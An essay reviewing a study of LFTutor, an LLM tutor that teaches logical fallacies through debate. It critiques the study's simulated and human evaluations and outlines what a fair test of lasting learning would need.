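*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LFTutor, a Socratic tutor that teaches fallacies through debate. LFTutor presents a fallacious passage from a US presidential debate, and the student defends it.

In one example, the passage argues that a candidate is unsuitable because a friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them. Here the weak point is the assumption that a friend's conduct reflects on the candidate. LFTutor asks for evidence if the student offers none and questions the connection if the student leaves it unexplained. It argues back only when the student has made a complete argument. A second LLM checks that each reply follows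 the chosen strategy.

Most of LFTutor's evaluation involved no human students. GPT-4o played a student who believed a fallacy, and another model judged 1,000 conversations for tutoring faults such as wandering off the subject, repeating the student's words or giving in. On average, LFTutor avoided each fault in 84.5% of conversations, compared with 31.2% for an ordinary LLM playing a teacher and 61.5% for the same LLM with instructions to avoid the faults.

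Twenty people then debated with LFTutor and with the ordinary LLM, and rated LFTutor as more helpful, at 4.15 out of 5 against 3.35. This comparison left out the LLM instructed to avoid the faults, which had done better than the ordinary LLM in the simulations. More importantly, nobody tested whether the participants could recognise a fallacy afterwards. Rani's results suggest that people may rate a tutor highly and learn nothing from it.

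The tutor is also designed as if every passage were fallacious. Shi's team counts it as a fault when the tutor changes its position, because LLMs often give in to bad arguments. But a student may have a good defence of the passage. If the scandal concerned money that the friend had raised for the candidate's campaign, the friend's conduct would be relevant, and a good teacher would concede the point. A tutor that never concedes may teach students that an argument of this form is always wrong.

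### What a fair test of lasting skill needs

A fair test has to come after a delay, because an advantage measured right after a conversation can vanish within a week, as it did in Jaidka's study. The delay also lets participants recover from the lesson, so tiredness doesn't affect the results. The AI must be absent during the test, or researchers will measure its skill together with the participant's.

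The arguments must be new to the participants, because someone who remembers the answer to one argument hasn't necessarily learned to judge others. In Jaidka's American sample, all three treated groups did better relative to the control group on items repeated from the first session, by 0.45 to 0.58 points on the five-point scale, but they had no advantage on new items.

The test must also include valid arguments, some of which look like fallacies, so that people can't score well by rejecting everything. Jaidka's paper describes its six original items as all misinformation in one place and as a mix of true and false in another, so it is hard to tell how much of the chatbot's initial gain came from better discernment and how much from general doubt.

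Rani's start-of-session test took place after a delay and without the AI. It included both real and fake news but had no comparison group. Jaidka's follow-up had a comparison group but repeated some items. Both studies used news items, so neither shows whether people learned to judge arguments.

The test also has to be large. If a lasting gain were as small as the chatbot's immediate gain in Jaidka's study, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a gain twice as large, about 400 per group would be enough. Jaidka's follow-up had about 535 people per group, and Shi's evaluation had 20 people in total.

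Shi's team could run such a test with its existing tutor, LFTutor. One group would debate with the tutor, another would spend the same time reading a lesson on fallacies, and a third would do something unrelated. Two weeks later, all three groups would judge arguments from a debate that the tutor had never used, half of which would be sound. If participants also rated their agreement with each conclusion before and after reading the argument, the researchers could see whether any skill at spotting fallacies made people less susceptible to them.
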